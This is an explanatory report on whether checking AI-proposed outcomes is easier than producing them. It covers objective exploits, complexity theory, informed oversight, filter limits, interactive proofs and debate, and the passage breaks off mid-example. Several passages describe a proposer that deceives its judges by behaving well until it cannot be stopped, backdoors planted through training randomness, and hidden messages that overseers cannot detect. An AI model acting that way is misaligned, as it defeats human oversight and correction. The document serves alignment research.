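# Is checking easier than producing? Judging the outcomes that superhuman AI systems propose

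## The claim, and how it would be used to test an objective

"Verification is easier than generation" is a common slogan in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Generating means producing something with a wanted property, such as a completed Sudoku grid that obeys the rules, and verifying means deciding whether a given thing has that property. Many researchers call verification "evaluation". Solving a Sudoku can take an hour, while checking a finished one takes a minute or two. Some alignment researchers expect a similar gap to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong system, or *proposer*, produces an outcome, a plan, a program or a proof. A *judge*, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, accepts or rejects it and need not be able to do the proposer's job.

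The difference in difficulty between checking and producing depends on the task. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Any layperson can see whether a website like Instagram works, though building it took a team of engineers years. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

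So the slogan doesn't hold for all tasks, and careful writers don't claim that it does. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research plan written mostly at DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assumed that for many tasks people want to solve, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour. "Easier" could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or something closer to the formal notions of difficulty in computer science. They made an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. A coin toss can answer such a question, so nearly all the work lies in checking the answer. They thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to come up with.

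In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge extends the idea from checking answers to judging states of the world. "It is relatively easy to understand if a hypothetical situation would be good," Millidge writes, whereas finding a path to it is much harder. If that is right, people can test a goal before any powerful system acts on it.

### Why an objective needs testing

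An *objective* is the goal, reward or utility function that developers build or train a system to pursue. It is usually a score, and the system looks for whatever makes that score high. Developers choose the score with certain outcomes in mind, but the system searches all the outcomes it can reach, which may include ones the developers didn't consider.

In the standard illustration, Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI and human values, suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, in the hope that this would make people happy. A system could learn the goal from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on alignment, replied that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* (2016) explains why this would not require malice. The score rises with the number of smiling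 faces and matter is limited, so the system scores highest by making as many copies as possible of the smallest thing that still counts as a smile. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme. In this example, the goal constrained neither the size of the faces nor whether anyone existed to smile.

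Yudkowsky uses the term "edge instantiation" for the pattern in which the best-scoring outcome tends to be at a weird edge of the space of possibilities, far from the examples that the people who wrote the objective had in mind. This report uses the broader term *exploit* for an outcome that scores high on the objective but that those people would reject if they understood it.

Even competent people can fail to notice such things in advance. The alignment encyclopedia Arbital gives a real case in its page on the *unforeseen maximum*. In a 2009 talk, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compressing the data from its senses. He expected this to motivate science and art, since both find hidden order in the world. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the system would do better by building devices that encrypt long, regular streams of ones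 and zeros and then reveal the key. Data that had looked like noise would then compress to almost nothing, and the system could repeat the trick forever. The page explains the oversight by saying that people searching for options look for good and normal ones, so an option that is both worthless and strange doesn't come to mind.

### The show-and-judge test

If people are bad at imagining exploits but good at recognising them, a natural remedy is to have a machine do the imagining.

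1. The authors state the objective, either by writing it down or by training a model of it on people's feedback.
2. A strong system searches for the outcome that scores best under that objective. It only describes the outcome and takes no action to bring it about.
3. People look at the result, as a plan, a simulation or a description, and say whether they would accept it.
4. If they object, the authors discard or repair the objective and return to the search. If nobody objects, the objective has survived a round.

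Given the smiling objective, the proposer would suggest molecular smiley faces. People would be appalled, and the people who wrote the objective would learn that it was flawed without doing much harm.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built a small working version in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their program starts with a rough model of what the user wants, called the reward model, and a separate model of how the environment behaves. It then generates hypothetical behaviours and asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Some of these behaviours have uncertain predicted rewards, some are simply new, and some have very low predicted rewards. The most important here are those with the highest predicted rewards. If the user dislikes one of them, the program has caught an exploit before any agent acted on it, and it retrains the reward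 model on the correction. The process repeats until the user is satisfied.

Current plans for using AI to do alignment research include a looser form of the same loop. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike suggests that in some areas researchers could write a rubric for good work, optimise against it, and refine it until it is hard enough to hack.

Each step of the test can go wrong, including the step where the AI shows people the outcome. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discusses an AI with a "preview" function, which describes what it will do before doing it. The AI can't describe the whole future in a conversation, so it has to summarise, and the summary may leave out a detail that would make the whole future worthless. An AI that knew people might mind the detail could point it out, but one that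 is wrong about what people value, and doesn't know how it is wrong, has no reason to mention that detail rather than any other.

Judging is also hard because an outcome's strangeness proves little about whether it is good. Leike and colleagues contrast an agent that exploits a bug in its simulator with AlphaGo's Move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned a 2016 game of the board game Go in the program's favour. A judge who rejects everything odd will reject brilliant outcomes along with the exploits, and those brilliant outcomes are much of the reason for building the system.

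Repairing an objective is also harder than it sounds. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a system that is supposed to fill a cauldron floods the workplace, because its score rises with the amount of water. Its designers then forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It moves less than that to build other agents, which flood the workplace instead. Blocking one extreme has made a similar extreme the new best option. Another round of searching could find the second flood too, so the example doesn't count against the test itself, but designers should expect to need many rounds.

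### Why the searcher has to be strong

Running the search with a weak system is cheaper and safer, but a weak system may return a good outcome even when the objective is bad.

Arbital's *Context disaster* describes how this happens with an objective of producing smiles. A young system with few options can only make people smile by doing its tasks well, so anyone watching it concludes that the objective works. As its abilities grow, it can also administer heroin, stretch people's mouths with steel fingers, and eventually make the molecular faces. The objective stays the same, but its best outcome changes from good to terrible as the options widen.

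Suppose that one option in a million is an exploit. A searcher that looks at a thousand random options has about one chance in a thousand of finding an exploit. A searcher that looks at a billion will find about a thousand of them, and it keeps whichever option scores highest. Arbital adds that when a score is an imperfect measure of what people value, picking the highest score also selects for cases where the score most overstates the value, and the problem gets worse as the number of options grows.

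Reddy and colleagues saw the effect of a narrow search in a toy navigation task. The map had a goal region in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. The agent started near the goal in training but in the trap's corner in the test. Two comparison methods got user feedback only on behaviour that the agent carried out in training, whether it was seeking reward or moving at random. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. The method that generated hypothetical behaviours could get feedback on any point on the map. It learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

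The experiment provides evidence about searching but hardly any about judging, because the "user" was a program that looked up whether a position lay inside the trap and so could not make a mistake. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a human would have more difficulty. Their search has a setting that keeps the invented behaviours realistic, and when it is set to zero, the results can be incomprehensible to the user. In the navigation task, which they had designed to need a free search, the freest search worked and the most realistic one did not. In a car-racing game, the most realistic search worked best. A search wide enough to find the exploits may therefore return behaviours that people can't understand.

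A strong searcher may also deceive the judges. Arbital describes a system that foresees that its programmers would change its objective if they learned of the heroin plan, and that therefore behaves well until they can no longer interfere. A proposer that aims to preserve the objective has the same reason to show the judges something harmless. The test needs a proposer that is at least as capable as the system people plan to deploy and that honestly reports the best outcome it finds.

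### Two questions

The slogan conflates two questions that the test has to answer. Let U(x) be the score the objective gives an outcome x, and V(x) be how much people actually value x. The first question is whether a particular proposed outcome x is bad, meaning that V(x) is low. The second is whether the objective has any bad high-scoring outcome, meaning that U(x) is high and V(x) is low for at least one x that a system could reach.

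The intuition that checking is easy is mostly about single items. Anyone can see that a universe of molecular smiley faces is bad, but Hibbard's proposal suggests that not everyone could have looked at the smiling objective and seen that it allowed such an outcome.

One rejected outcome settles the question about the objective, since it is an example of the very thing people feared. An accepted outcome settles much less. It shows that one high-scoring outcome is fine, and how far that reassures anyone depends on how thorough the search was and on whether the deployed system will face the same options. (Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the work they require, treats checking a single item and ruling out every bad item as different kinds of problem.)

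### Three strengths of the claim

Even about a single outcome, "checking is easier" can mean things of very different strength.

The weakest version of the claim, which Leike and colleagues assumed, is that checking a thing takes less work than producing it. A stronger version is that checking is easy in absolute terms, so ordinary judges can do it in the time they have. The strongest version, the no-miss claim, is that a judge will let no fatal exploit through. It rules out *false acceptance*, meaning a judge approving something bad, wherever a single mistake would be ruinous.

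The relative claim can be true of a piece of software when the other two are false. Suppose that a proposer writes the code for training a new AI model, which ten engineers would have needed a year to write, and ten reviewers read it in two months. Checking took a sixth of the work that producing would have, so the relative claim holds. But twenty person-months of expert reading is not easy by any ordinary standard, so the absolute claim fails. The no-miss claim also fails if the reviewers find a hundred bugs but miss one line, which controls the random numbers used in training. Leike points out in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that someone who controls only this randomness can plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, and that a reviewer who doesn't know of the trick will miss it.

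How much the missed line matters depends on how people use the judge. For ordinary delegation, a reviewer who catches most faults at a sixth of the cost is good value. The show-and-judge test needs a more reliable judge, because each round of repair removes only the exploits that the judges recognise. If a thousand exploits exist and the judges would recognise 99% of them, ten remain, and a strong optimiser may well find one of them.

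In the software case, the reviewers read everything and missed the line, but they might have understood the danger at once if another reviewer or another AI system had pointed to the line and explained it. *Recognition once shown* is the ability to see that an exploit is bad after being shown the exploit or an explanation of it. A judge can have this ability and still be very bad at finding exploits unaided, and much of the dispute is over how far the ability extends.

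The claim became prominent mainly through Leike, who wrote the 2022 essay while at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputes it, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) he names the ease of verification as the main difference between their views. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since published *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). The evidence on the question includes theorems about what a weak checker can confirm, experiments in which weak judges assess stronger systems, studies of people checking other people's work, and the exploits and proofs that AI systems have already produced.

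## What complexity theory proves about checking one answer

Much of the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from computer science. The conjecture P ≠ NP looks like a precise version of this idea, but it covers much less, and explaining how much less requires a few definitions.

### Witnesses

A host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Bo and Cy, and four conditions apply:

- Ann or Bo comes, or both.
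- If Ann comes, Cy comes.
- Bo and Cy do not both come.
- If Bo comes, Ann comes.

Only one of the eight possible guest lists meets all four conditions, the one with Ann and Cy but not Bo. Deciding whether such a list exists is an example of what computer scientists call *satisfiability*, or SAT. An instance of SAT consists of true-or-false choices and conditions on them, and the question is whether any combination of choices meets every condition.

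Anyone who doubts the host's answer can check the list against the four conditions. The list is a *witness*, a piece of evidence that lets a judge confirm an answer quickly.

If the host adds a fifth condition, that Bo comes if Cy comes, no list works any more. The host can prove this by going through all eight lists. But with 300 possible guests, there would be more lists than atoms in the observable universe, and nobody knows of any short evidence that would always convince a doubter that none works.

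Complexity theorists call a method quick if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as n² or n³ for a question n symbols long. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly. *NP* is the class whose "yes" answers have short witnesses that a computer can check quickly, and *coNP* is the class whose "no" answers do. "Does some guest list meet all the conditions?" is in NP and "Does every guest list break a condition?" is in coNP, because a list that meets all the conditions is a witness for "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

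Every question in P is also in NP and coNP, since a judge can ignore the witness and work out the answer alone. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some questions in NP are not in P.

### What P ≠ NP would establish

If the conjecture is true, some questions have witnesses that are quick to check, but no quick method finds a witness whenever one exists. SAT would be one of these questions, because Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that a quick method for SAT would yield a quick method for everything in NP.

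That would establish that checking takes less work than producing for some problems. Many other problems in NP are quick both to solve and to check. The conjecture also concerns only the worst case. It rules out a method that is quick on every instance, but not methods that are quick on nearly every instance anybody cares about. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the present as "Optiland", in which AI and other advances in computing provide most of the benefits that P = NP would bring while cryptographic codes stay unbroken. In Optiland, finding answers to many practical problems is easy even if the conjecture is true.

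Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, and in June 2026 the post's author saw no viable approach to a proof. A proof is difficult because it must cover every possible quick algorithm, including those that work in ways that make no sense to anyone. The post gives a joke method for deciding whether a network of people contains k people who all know one another. The method computes a certain list of numbers from the network (its eigenvalues) and answers "yes" if two numbers at prime positions in the list differ by more than 1/k. It doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP has to exclude it, along with infinitely many other methods that nobody has thought of. Allender and Williams (2025) objected in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that a supposed proof published in a journal made an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

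Even a correct proof would be about properties precise enough for a computer to check. The definition of NP assumes a quick and reliable checker, but in the show-and-judge test the checker is a person, and whether a person meets that assumption is a question about people.

### An exploit is a witness, a harmless outcome is not

The difference between "there is" and "for all" carries over to objectives. U(x) is again the score of an outcome x, and V(x) is its value to people. A score above some number t counts as high, and an outcome whose value is below some number a is unacceptable. "This objective has an exploit" means that there is an x with U(x) above t and V(x) below a. "This objective has no exploit" means that for all x with U(x) above t, V(x) is at least a.

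Whether an exploit exists has the form of a question in NP, and an exploit is a witness if the judge can recognise it as bad. A judge can easily recognise the molecular smiley faces as bad. An exploit that a judge can't recognise isn't a witness for that judge, but sometimes an explanation will help, and then the witness is the outcome together with the explanation.

The claim that no exploit exists has the form of a question in coNP. If an outcome consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, there are 1,048,576 possible outcomes, and a judge who inspects one per second without stopping needs about 12 days to check them all. With 40 choices, which is fewer than any serious plan involves, checking them all takes about 35,000 years.

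The judge could inspect a random sample instead. If a million random outcomes are all harmless, the judge can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in a million are exploits. But the 1.1 trillion outcomes that 40 choices allow could still include about 3.3 million exploits, and a system that maximises the score doesn't pick at random. *Testing v. informal reasoning*, which defends testing, quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's similar complaint about software, that tests can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

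The show-and-judge test avoids sampling by having the proposer search for the outcome with the highest score. But "this outcome has the highest score" is also a "for all" claim, because it means no other outcome scores higher. Judges who look at the outcome learn whether it is acceptable, but not whether a worse outcome scores higher.

For some well-behaved objectives, the proposer can prove that no better solution exists. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that linear programming and convex optimisation, which handle objectives with roughly a single peak, produce certificates that a solution is optimal. A phone could verify a solution that a large computer took a long time to find. An objective learned from pictures of smiling people is unlikely to have such a simple shape.

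So a "for all" claim can have a short witness. Primes are another example from the same article. A number is prime if no smaller number above 1 divides it, and a large number has far too many possible divisors to try them all. Yet mathematicians can attach a certificate that a computer checks quickly. If every question in coNP had such certificates for its "yes" answers, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but this too is unproved.

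The theory of interactive proofs shows that a judge who can question the proposer may do better than one who only reads a certificate. A judge can also accept less than certainty. Micali's *Computationally-Sound Proofs* shows that, under an extra assumption, even the hardest claims in coNP have short proofs if false proofs only have to be infeasible to find.

Checking an objective may still be easier than finding a safe one. Saying that an objective has no exploits is a "for all" claim. Saying that such an objective exists puts a "there is" in front of it, which generally makes the problem harder. Mason DiCicco proved a result of this kind about reductions in *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026). A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another that has the same answer. Checking a proposed reduction is a "for all" problem.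 Deciding whether any short reduction exists is one level higher in the standard hierarchy of difficulty, although nobody has proved that the levels differ. If objectives behave like reductions, checking one is easier than finding a safe one, but this helps people little because checking is also infeasible.

### A program that halts

Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) gives an example in which producing an answer is trivial but checking one is impossible in general. The task is to write a program that *halts*, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. A program that prints "hello" and ends is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

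Wentworth argues that intuitions about P and NP come from a biased sample. NP consists by definition of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The P ≠ NP conjecture therefore supports only the claim that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation", which he finds much less impressive. One commenter on the post extended this to working life, saying that people outsource the tasks whose results they can check, so the tasks that come to mind when they think about delegation are mostly checkable.

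Halting is one of many undecidable properties of programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains how Alfonseca and colleagues applied the theorem to the safety of AI systems. Melo, Máximo and colleagues applied it to alignment in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024).

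But *Design, Implement and Verify* objects that this argument would also seem to rule out useful software of any kind. Programmers develop a program together with an understanding of why it works, rather than starting with an arbitrary program and trying to work out what it does. Melo and colleagues likewise recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties. This answer is good for conventional software but weaker for neural networks, which developers train without knowing in detail how the result works.

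Melo and colleagues also point out that the problem becomes decidable for a system that always stops and takes inputs of a fixed length. A checker can try all 2^L inputs of L bits, but at one input a second, 40-bit inputs would take the same 35,000 years. They suggest an alternative that needs less computation, in which a judge function inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The system's safety then depends entirely on the judge function's accuracy, and they concede that defining this function is the main difficulty.

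Other commenters on Wentworth's post thought that the halting example compares unlike things. The producer can choose any program that halts and will choose an obvious one, while the checker has to handle every program that anyone could write. Checking is also easy if the checker is given only obvious programs. For example, the checker can see that a program has no loops or recursive calls, and such a program always halts.

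One commenter defended the standard intuition with an argument about *proof systems*. A proof system for a question defines what counts as a proof of a "yes" answer and how a judge checks it. A "yes" must have a proof exactly when it is true. Given any method that finds such a proof when one exists and otherwise reports that there is none, we can define a second proof system in which the proof is a blank page and the judge checks it by running the method. The second system is as trustworthy as the first, and checking in it takes as much work as generating a proof in the first. So if we can choose the proof system freely, checking is never harder than generating.

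This is correct, but it doesn't help a weak judge, because in the second system the judge does all of the proposer's work. The commenter acknowledged that this half of the argument is only the familiar fact that P is contained in NP. The other half is the conjecture itself, that some problems have a proof system in which checking is feasible but no system in which generating is feasible.

### Sending it back

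A judge doesn't have to decide whether every program halts. If someone asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in standard arithmetic, the sensible response is to ask for another. The judge can also require a proof that the program halts and reject any proof that is too hard to follow. Turing's theorem is then no obstacle, because the judge approves only programs that come with a readable proof.

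Website owners already do this. A commenter gave the example of sites that don't let users post raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless. These sites instead accept a simpler notation that makes harmful content much easier to rule out.

Refusing whatever is unclear would throw out good work that is hard to explain, such as AlphaGo's Move 37. The policy also assumes that judges know when they are confused. Another participant objected that an adversary would look for work that fools the judge, and a judge who feels sure would not refuse it. The defender of the policy agreed that a program could contain a subtle trick of this kind, but strongly expected that someone else could point it out and that the judge would then see it. Turing's and Rice's theorems don't address that expectation, which is about whether a judge can recognize a trick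 once it has been pointed out.

Some mathematics supports the claim that checking is easier than producing. If a guest list has to meet 10,000 conditions, a judge must check all of them to confirm that the list works, but needs only one broken condition to reject it, and someone else can point to that condition. *Naysayer proofs*, by Seres, Glaeser and Bonneau, shows that something like this holds for everything in NP. A "naysayer" can convince a judge that a false proof is invalid with a message of constant size, which the judge checks in constant time, however long the original proof is. Jan Leike relies on the informal version in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he says that confirming a bug that a language model has pointed out is much easier than finding it.

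A naysayer's objection is a witness that the work has a flaw, but its silence does not prove that the work is sound. A sceptical commenter described a loop in which an AI system reports a problem, people fix it, and the system reports the next one. When the system eventually reports nothing, people would like to conclude that the work is sound, but for that they need to trust that it would have found and reported any remaining problem.

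### Easy to make, hard to recognise

The halting example depends on contorted programs that nobody has to write. Other properties are hard to check even for ordinary examples. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second. But nobody knows how to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors without finding them, and no known method can find factors this large in a reasonable time on existing computers.

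A *hash function* gives another example. It turns any input into a fixed-length string of apparent gibberish, and it is quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Producing the hash of a prime is easy. Recognising a string as the hash of a prime is not. (The example needs a limit on the size of the prime, since otherwise nearly every string might qualify.)

In both cases the producer holds a witness and could hand it over. Some properties don't allow even that, as a few of these examples and others from Arbital's *Informed oversight* show:

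| Property | How to produce an example | Short evidence that it qualifies | Short evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two primes | Multiply two primes | The two primes | The full list of its prime factors |
| Hash of a prime | Hash a prime | The prime | None known |
| Part of a full solution to a giant Sudoku | Solve the puzzle and copy out part | The full solution | None known |
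| String that is not the hash of any short input starting with 111 | Pick a string at random | None known | The input |
| Cat picture with no hidden message | Take a photograph | None known | The message and how to read it |

The hidden message is the most worrying entry, because the claim "this plan contains nothing harmful that I have missed" has the same form. Anyone who finds the harm in a plan can present it as a witness, but even an honest producer has no witness to show that a plan is harmless. A commenter under Wentworth's post thought that some questions about plans could be harder than coNP. For example, whether a sequence of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world depends on how others would respond, what could follow, and so on, as in a board game.

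Arbital uses these examples to describe the informed oversight problem, which Paul Christiano has also written about. An overseer rewards an agent and wants it to do its honest best. This can fail even when the overseer is smarter than the agent, because the agent may have had thoughts while choosing its output that the overseer never had. For example, an overseer who could solve the giant Sudoku might find a different solution from the agent's and be unable to tell whether the agent's fragment belongs to any solution.

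Undisclosed copying works the same way. A writer who copies a story from an obscure book knows where it came from. A far more intelligent editor who hasn't read the book lacks that fact, and general intelligence is a poor substitute for it.

An overseer who can't tell clean cat pictures from those with hidden messages also has to give both the same reward, so the agent gains nothing by keeping its pictures clean. If it has some other reason to hide messages, the reward won't stop it.

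One remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's reasoning as well as its output, but the overseer must then understand how the agent thinks. For the fourth row of the table, the overseer could require the agent to choose its string by a provably random process, though a discussion on Arbital expresses doubt that this would extend to very different problems. A commenter there recast the whole problem as one of obtaining the arguments against an output. The overseer could reward such arguments, but if the agent that chooses the output also receives the reward, it will favour outputs about which there is a lot to say.

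If a smarter overseer can miss these things, a weaker one can too. The judge in the show-and-judge test is weaker than the proposer and lacks the proposer's private information.

### Limits on filters and certificates

Several recent theorems are about weak judges in general. A filter is a judge that sits between a language model and its users and blocks harmful requests or answers. Developers would like filters to use much less compute than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that for some language models no efficient filter on requests can work, because no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones. It also identifies a setting in which filtering the answers is intractable. The paper concludes that filters outside the model cannot provide safety on their own.

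These results show that such models exist, but not that the models people use are among them, or that a filter will miss the requests people send in practice. They also rest on cryptographic assumptions, which are stronger than P ≠ NP because they require certain problems to be hard on typical instances. Most experts accept these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

A different sort of limit applies to agreeing on an objective in advance. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, imagines a human and an AI who exchange messages until they agree, closely enough and with high probability, on the expected value of an objective. Both are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, and each knows what the other could initially know. For a single task, the number of messages they need is at most on the order of

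D + 1/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states of the task, ε is the disagreement they tolerate and δ is the chance of failure they tolerate. With 40 yes-or-no features, D is over a trillion. Nayebi also proves that no protocol can escape the growing cost when the number of tasks or agents becomes exponentially large.

D appears in the formula because the two aren't assumed to start from the same beliefs. If they share a common prior, meaning the same initial probabilities, an earlier theorem by Scott Aaronson removes D. The formula concerns agreement about an objective across a whole task, so it doesn't show how hard it is to judge one outcome that somebody has already found.

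*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) considers procedures for certifying that a whole AI system is aligned. A perfect procedure would never certify a misaligned system (soundness), would certify every aligned one, would cover an unlimited range of inputs (generality), and would finish in polynomial time (speed). Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of soundness, generality and speed, but not all three. Checking every case is sound and general but slow. Checking a small network over a limited range of inputs is sound and can be fast, but it is not general. Scoring a system with a reward model trained on human feedback is fast and general, but it makes mistakes.

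Part of the argument relies on the doubtful assumption that two systems could give identical outputs on every possible input and still differ in how aligned they are. As one example, Agarwal cites game-playing agents that learned to run to the end of a level when their developers wanted them to fetch the coin there. But those agents behaved differently from coin-seekers once the researchers moved the coin, so their outputs were not identical on every input. The part about computing time is better supported, since Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, and so as hard as SAT.

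The definition of generality is also very strict, because the procedure must approve every aligned system. Agarwal notes that certification becomes possible again if the procedure may reject some aligned systems or the certificate covers only a limited range of inputs. A judge who sends back anything unclear is already making the first concession.

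## Interactive proofs and debate: checking claims too large to inspect

A claim such as "this objective has no exploit" may have no short proof for a judge to read. But a judge who can ask randomly chosen questions can check far more than one who only reads.

*MIP*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) explains this with two networks of points joined by lines. A system claims that no relabelling of the points turns one network into the other. The claim covers every possible relabelling, and nobody has found a short proof that works in every case. So the judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, scrambles its labels and asks the system which network it was. If the claim is true, a powerful enough system can always tell. If it is false, the scrambled copy gives no information about which network was chosen, so the system can only guess. Its chance of guessing right twenty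 times in a row is about one in a million.

Complexity theorists call this an *interactive proof*. They call the proposer the *prover* and the judge the *verifier*. The verifier must work quickly and may make random choices. The prover has unlimited computing power, but the verifier can't assume it is honest. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and any prover must have at most a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

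### Counting the exploits

The scrambled-label trick only works for networks, but a method called *sum-check* works for any claim about a count, as long as what is being counted can be written as a formula. "This objective has no exploit" is a claim about a count, because it means the number of outcomes with a high score and a low value is zero.

The small formula "x1 or x2" is enough to show the method. It is true for three of the four combinations of true and false. With 1 for true and 0 for false, we can write it as x1 + x2 − x1·x2, which is 0 when both variables are 0 and 1 for the other three combinations. The four results therefore add up to 3, the number of combinations that make the formula true. The arithmetic version also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1, and the method depends on this. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means we keep only the remainder after dividing by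 101.

1. The prover claims that the count is 3.
2. The verifier asks for the sum over both values of x2, with x1 left as an unknown X. An honest prover sends X + 1. The verifier tries X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, which matches the claim.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x1, say 5. The prover's expression gives 6, so the prover now has to defend the claim that the sum over x2 is 6 when x1 is 5.
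4. The verifier asks for the formula with x1 = 5 and x2 left as an unknown X. An honest prover sends 5 − 4X. At 0 and 1 this gives 5 + 1 = 6, which matches again.
5. The verifier picks a random number for x2, say 7. The prover's expression gives −23, which is 78 modulo 101. The verifier puts 5 and 7 into the original formula, also gets 78, and accepts.

Suppose that the prover lies and says the count is zero. The values of its line at 0 and 1 must then add up to 0, so it can't send the true line, X + 1. It might send 1 − 2X. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, and these two meet at X = 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover has to defend another false number in the next round. If the verifier picks 5, the prover's line gives 92, but the true sum is 6. The prover can then send 5 − 19X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 92, but this line meets the true one only at 0.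 If the verifier then picks 7, the prover's line gives 74, the formula gives 78, and the verifier rejects the claim.

The prover has at most a 1 in 101 chance of avoiding detection in each round, so the verifier accepts a false count with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

For a formula with 40 yes-or-no choices, sum-check replaces about 1.1 trillion inspections with 40 rounds of questions. The verifier needs a prime modulus larger than the number of outcomes, since otherwise a count above zero could leave a remainder of zero. A modulus that large also makes the chance of a successful lie negligible for a formula of ordinary length. The prover still has to add up every case, but the verifier only has to do some arithmetic correctly and keep each random number secret until the prover has answered.

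Around 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then Shamir, used this kind of arithmetic to show that a verifier with one prover can check exactly the questions in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can settle, however long it takes, with memory limited to a fixed power of the question's length. The theorem, IP = PSPACE, covers everything in NP and coNP, as well as questions such as who wins a board game of limited length. A question about a strategy for taking over the world might have the same form as the board game question.

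Two provers who can't talk to each other let a verifier check even more, because it can compare their answers, as a detective does with two suspects. Ji and colleagues studied provers who share quantum entanglement, which can correlate their answers without letting them communicate. Their theorem, MIP* = RE, means that a quick verifier can check any "yes" answer that a computer could confirm in a finite time, however long, including the claim that a program halts. If the program does halt, the provers can always pass the verifier's test, and if it doesn't, they pass at most half the time. *MIPco=coRE* (2025) proves the complementary result, for claims that a program never halts, under a different mathematical model of entanglement.

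This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because the provers do the deciding, and MIP* = RE doesn't limit their computation or the entanglement they share. Nobody can build such provers, but the results show that a judge's weakness alone hardly limits what the judge can check.

### Human judgement is not a formula

In the last step of sum-check, the verifier put 5 and 7 into the formula. If the formula includes "a person would call this outcome bad", nobody can calculate its value at 5 and 7. A person can judge a plan whose two choices are "yes" and "no", but not one whose choices are "5" and "7", because such a plan has no meaning.

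The theory treats human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when everyone involved can consult an oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE does not relativise. UK AISI's alignment team says that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

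Developers could get around this by training a model to predict people's judgements. Such a model is a known circuit, so a prover could in principle show that the model rates no high-scoring outcome as bad. But a strong search tends to find outcomes that exploit the model's errors about people's judgements, and the proof wouldn't cover those errors.

One prover is generally not enough when the judgements come from a black box. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a person would accept every one, and the prover claims that they are all fine. A judge who reads 100 clauses at random will miss a single bad one 99% of the time. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that rules out a general remedy. If the result depends on every one of the black box's answers being right, and the answers follow no pattern, the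 verifier has to check them all.

A rival system that had read the whole contract and wanted to win could simply point to the bad clause.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum debate game. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

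Counting primes shows how a debate can shrink a large claim to a small one. There are six primes below 16, but one debater, Alice, says there are seven. The other debater, Bob, says she is wrong.

- Alice has to split her total. She says that there are four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the three.
- Alice says that there is one from 8 to 11 and there are two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the two.
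- Alice says that there is one in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the second.
- Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob challenges 15.

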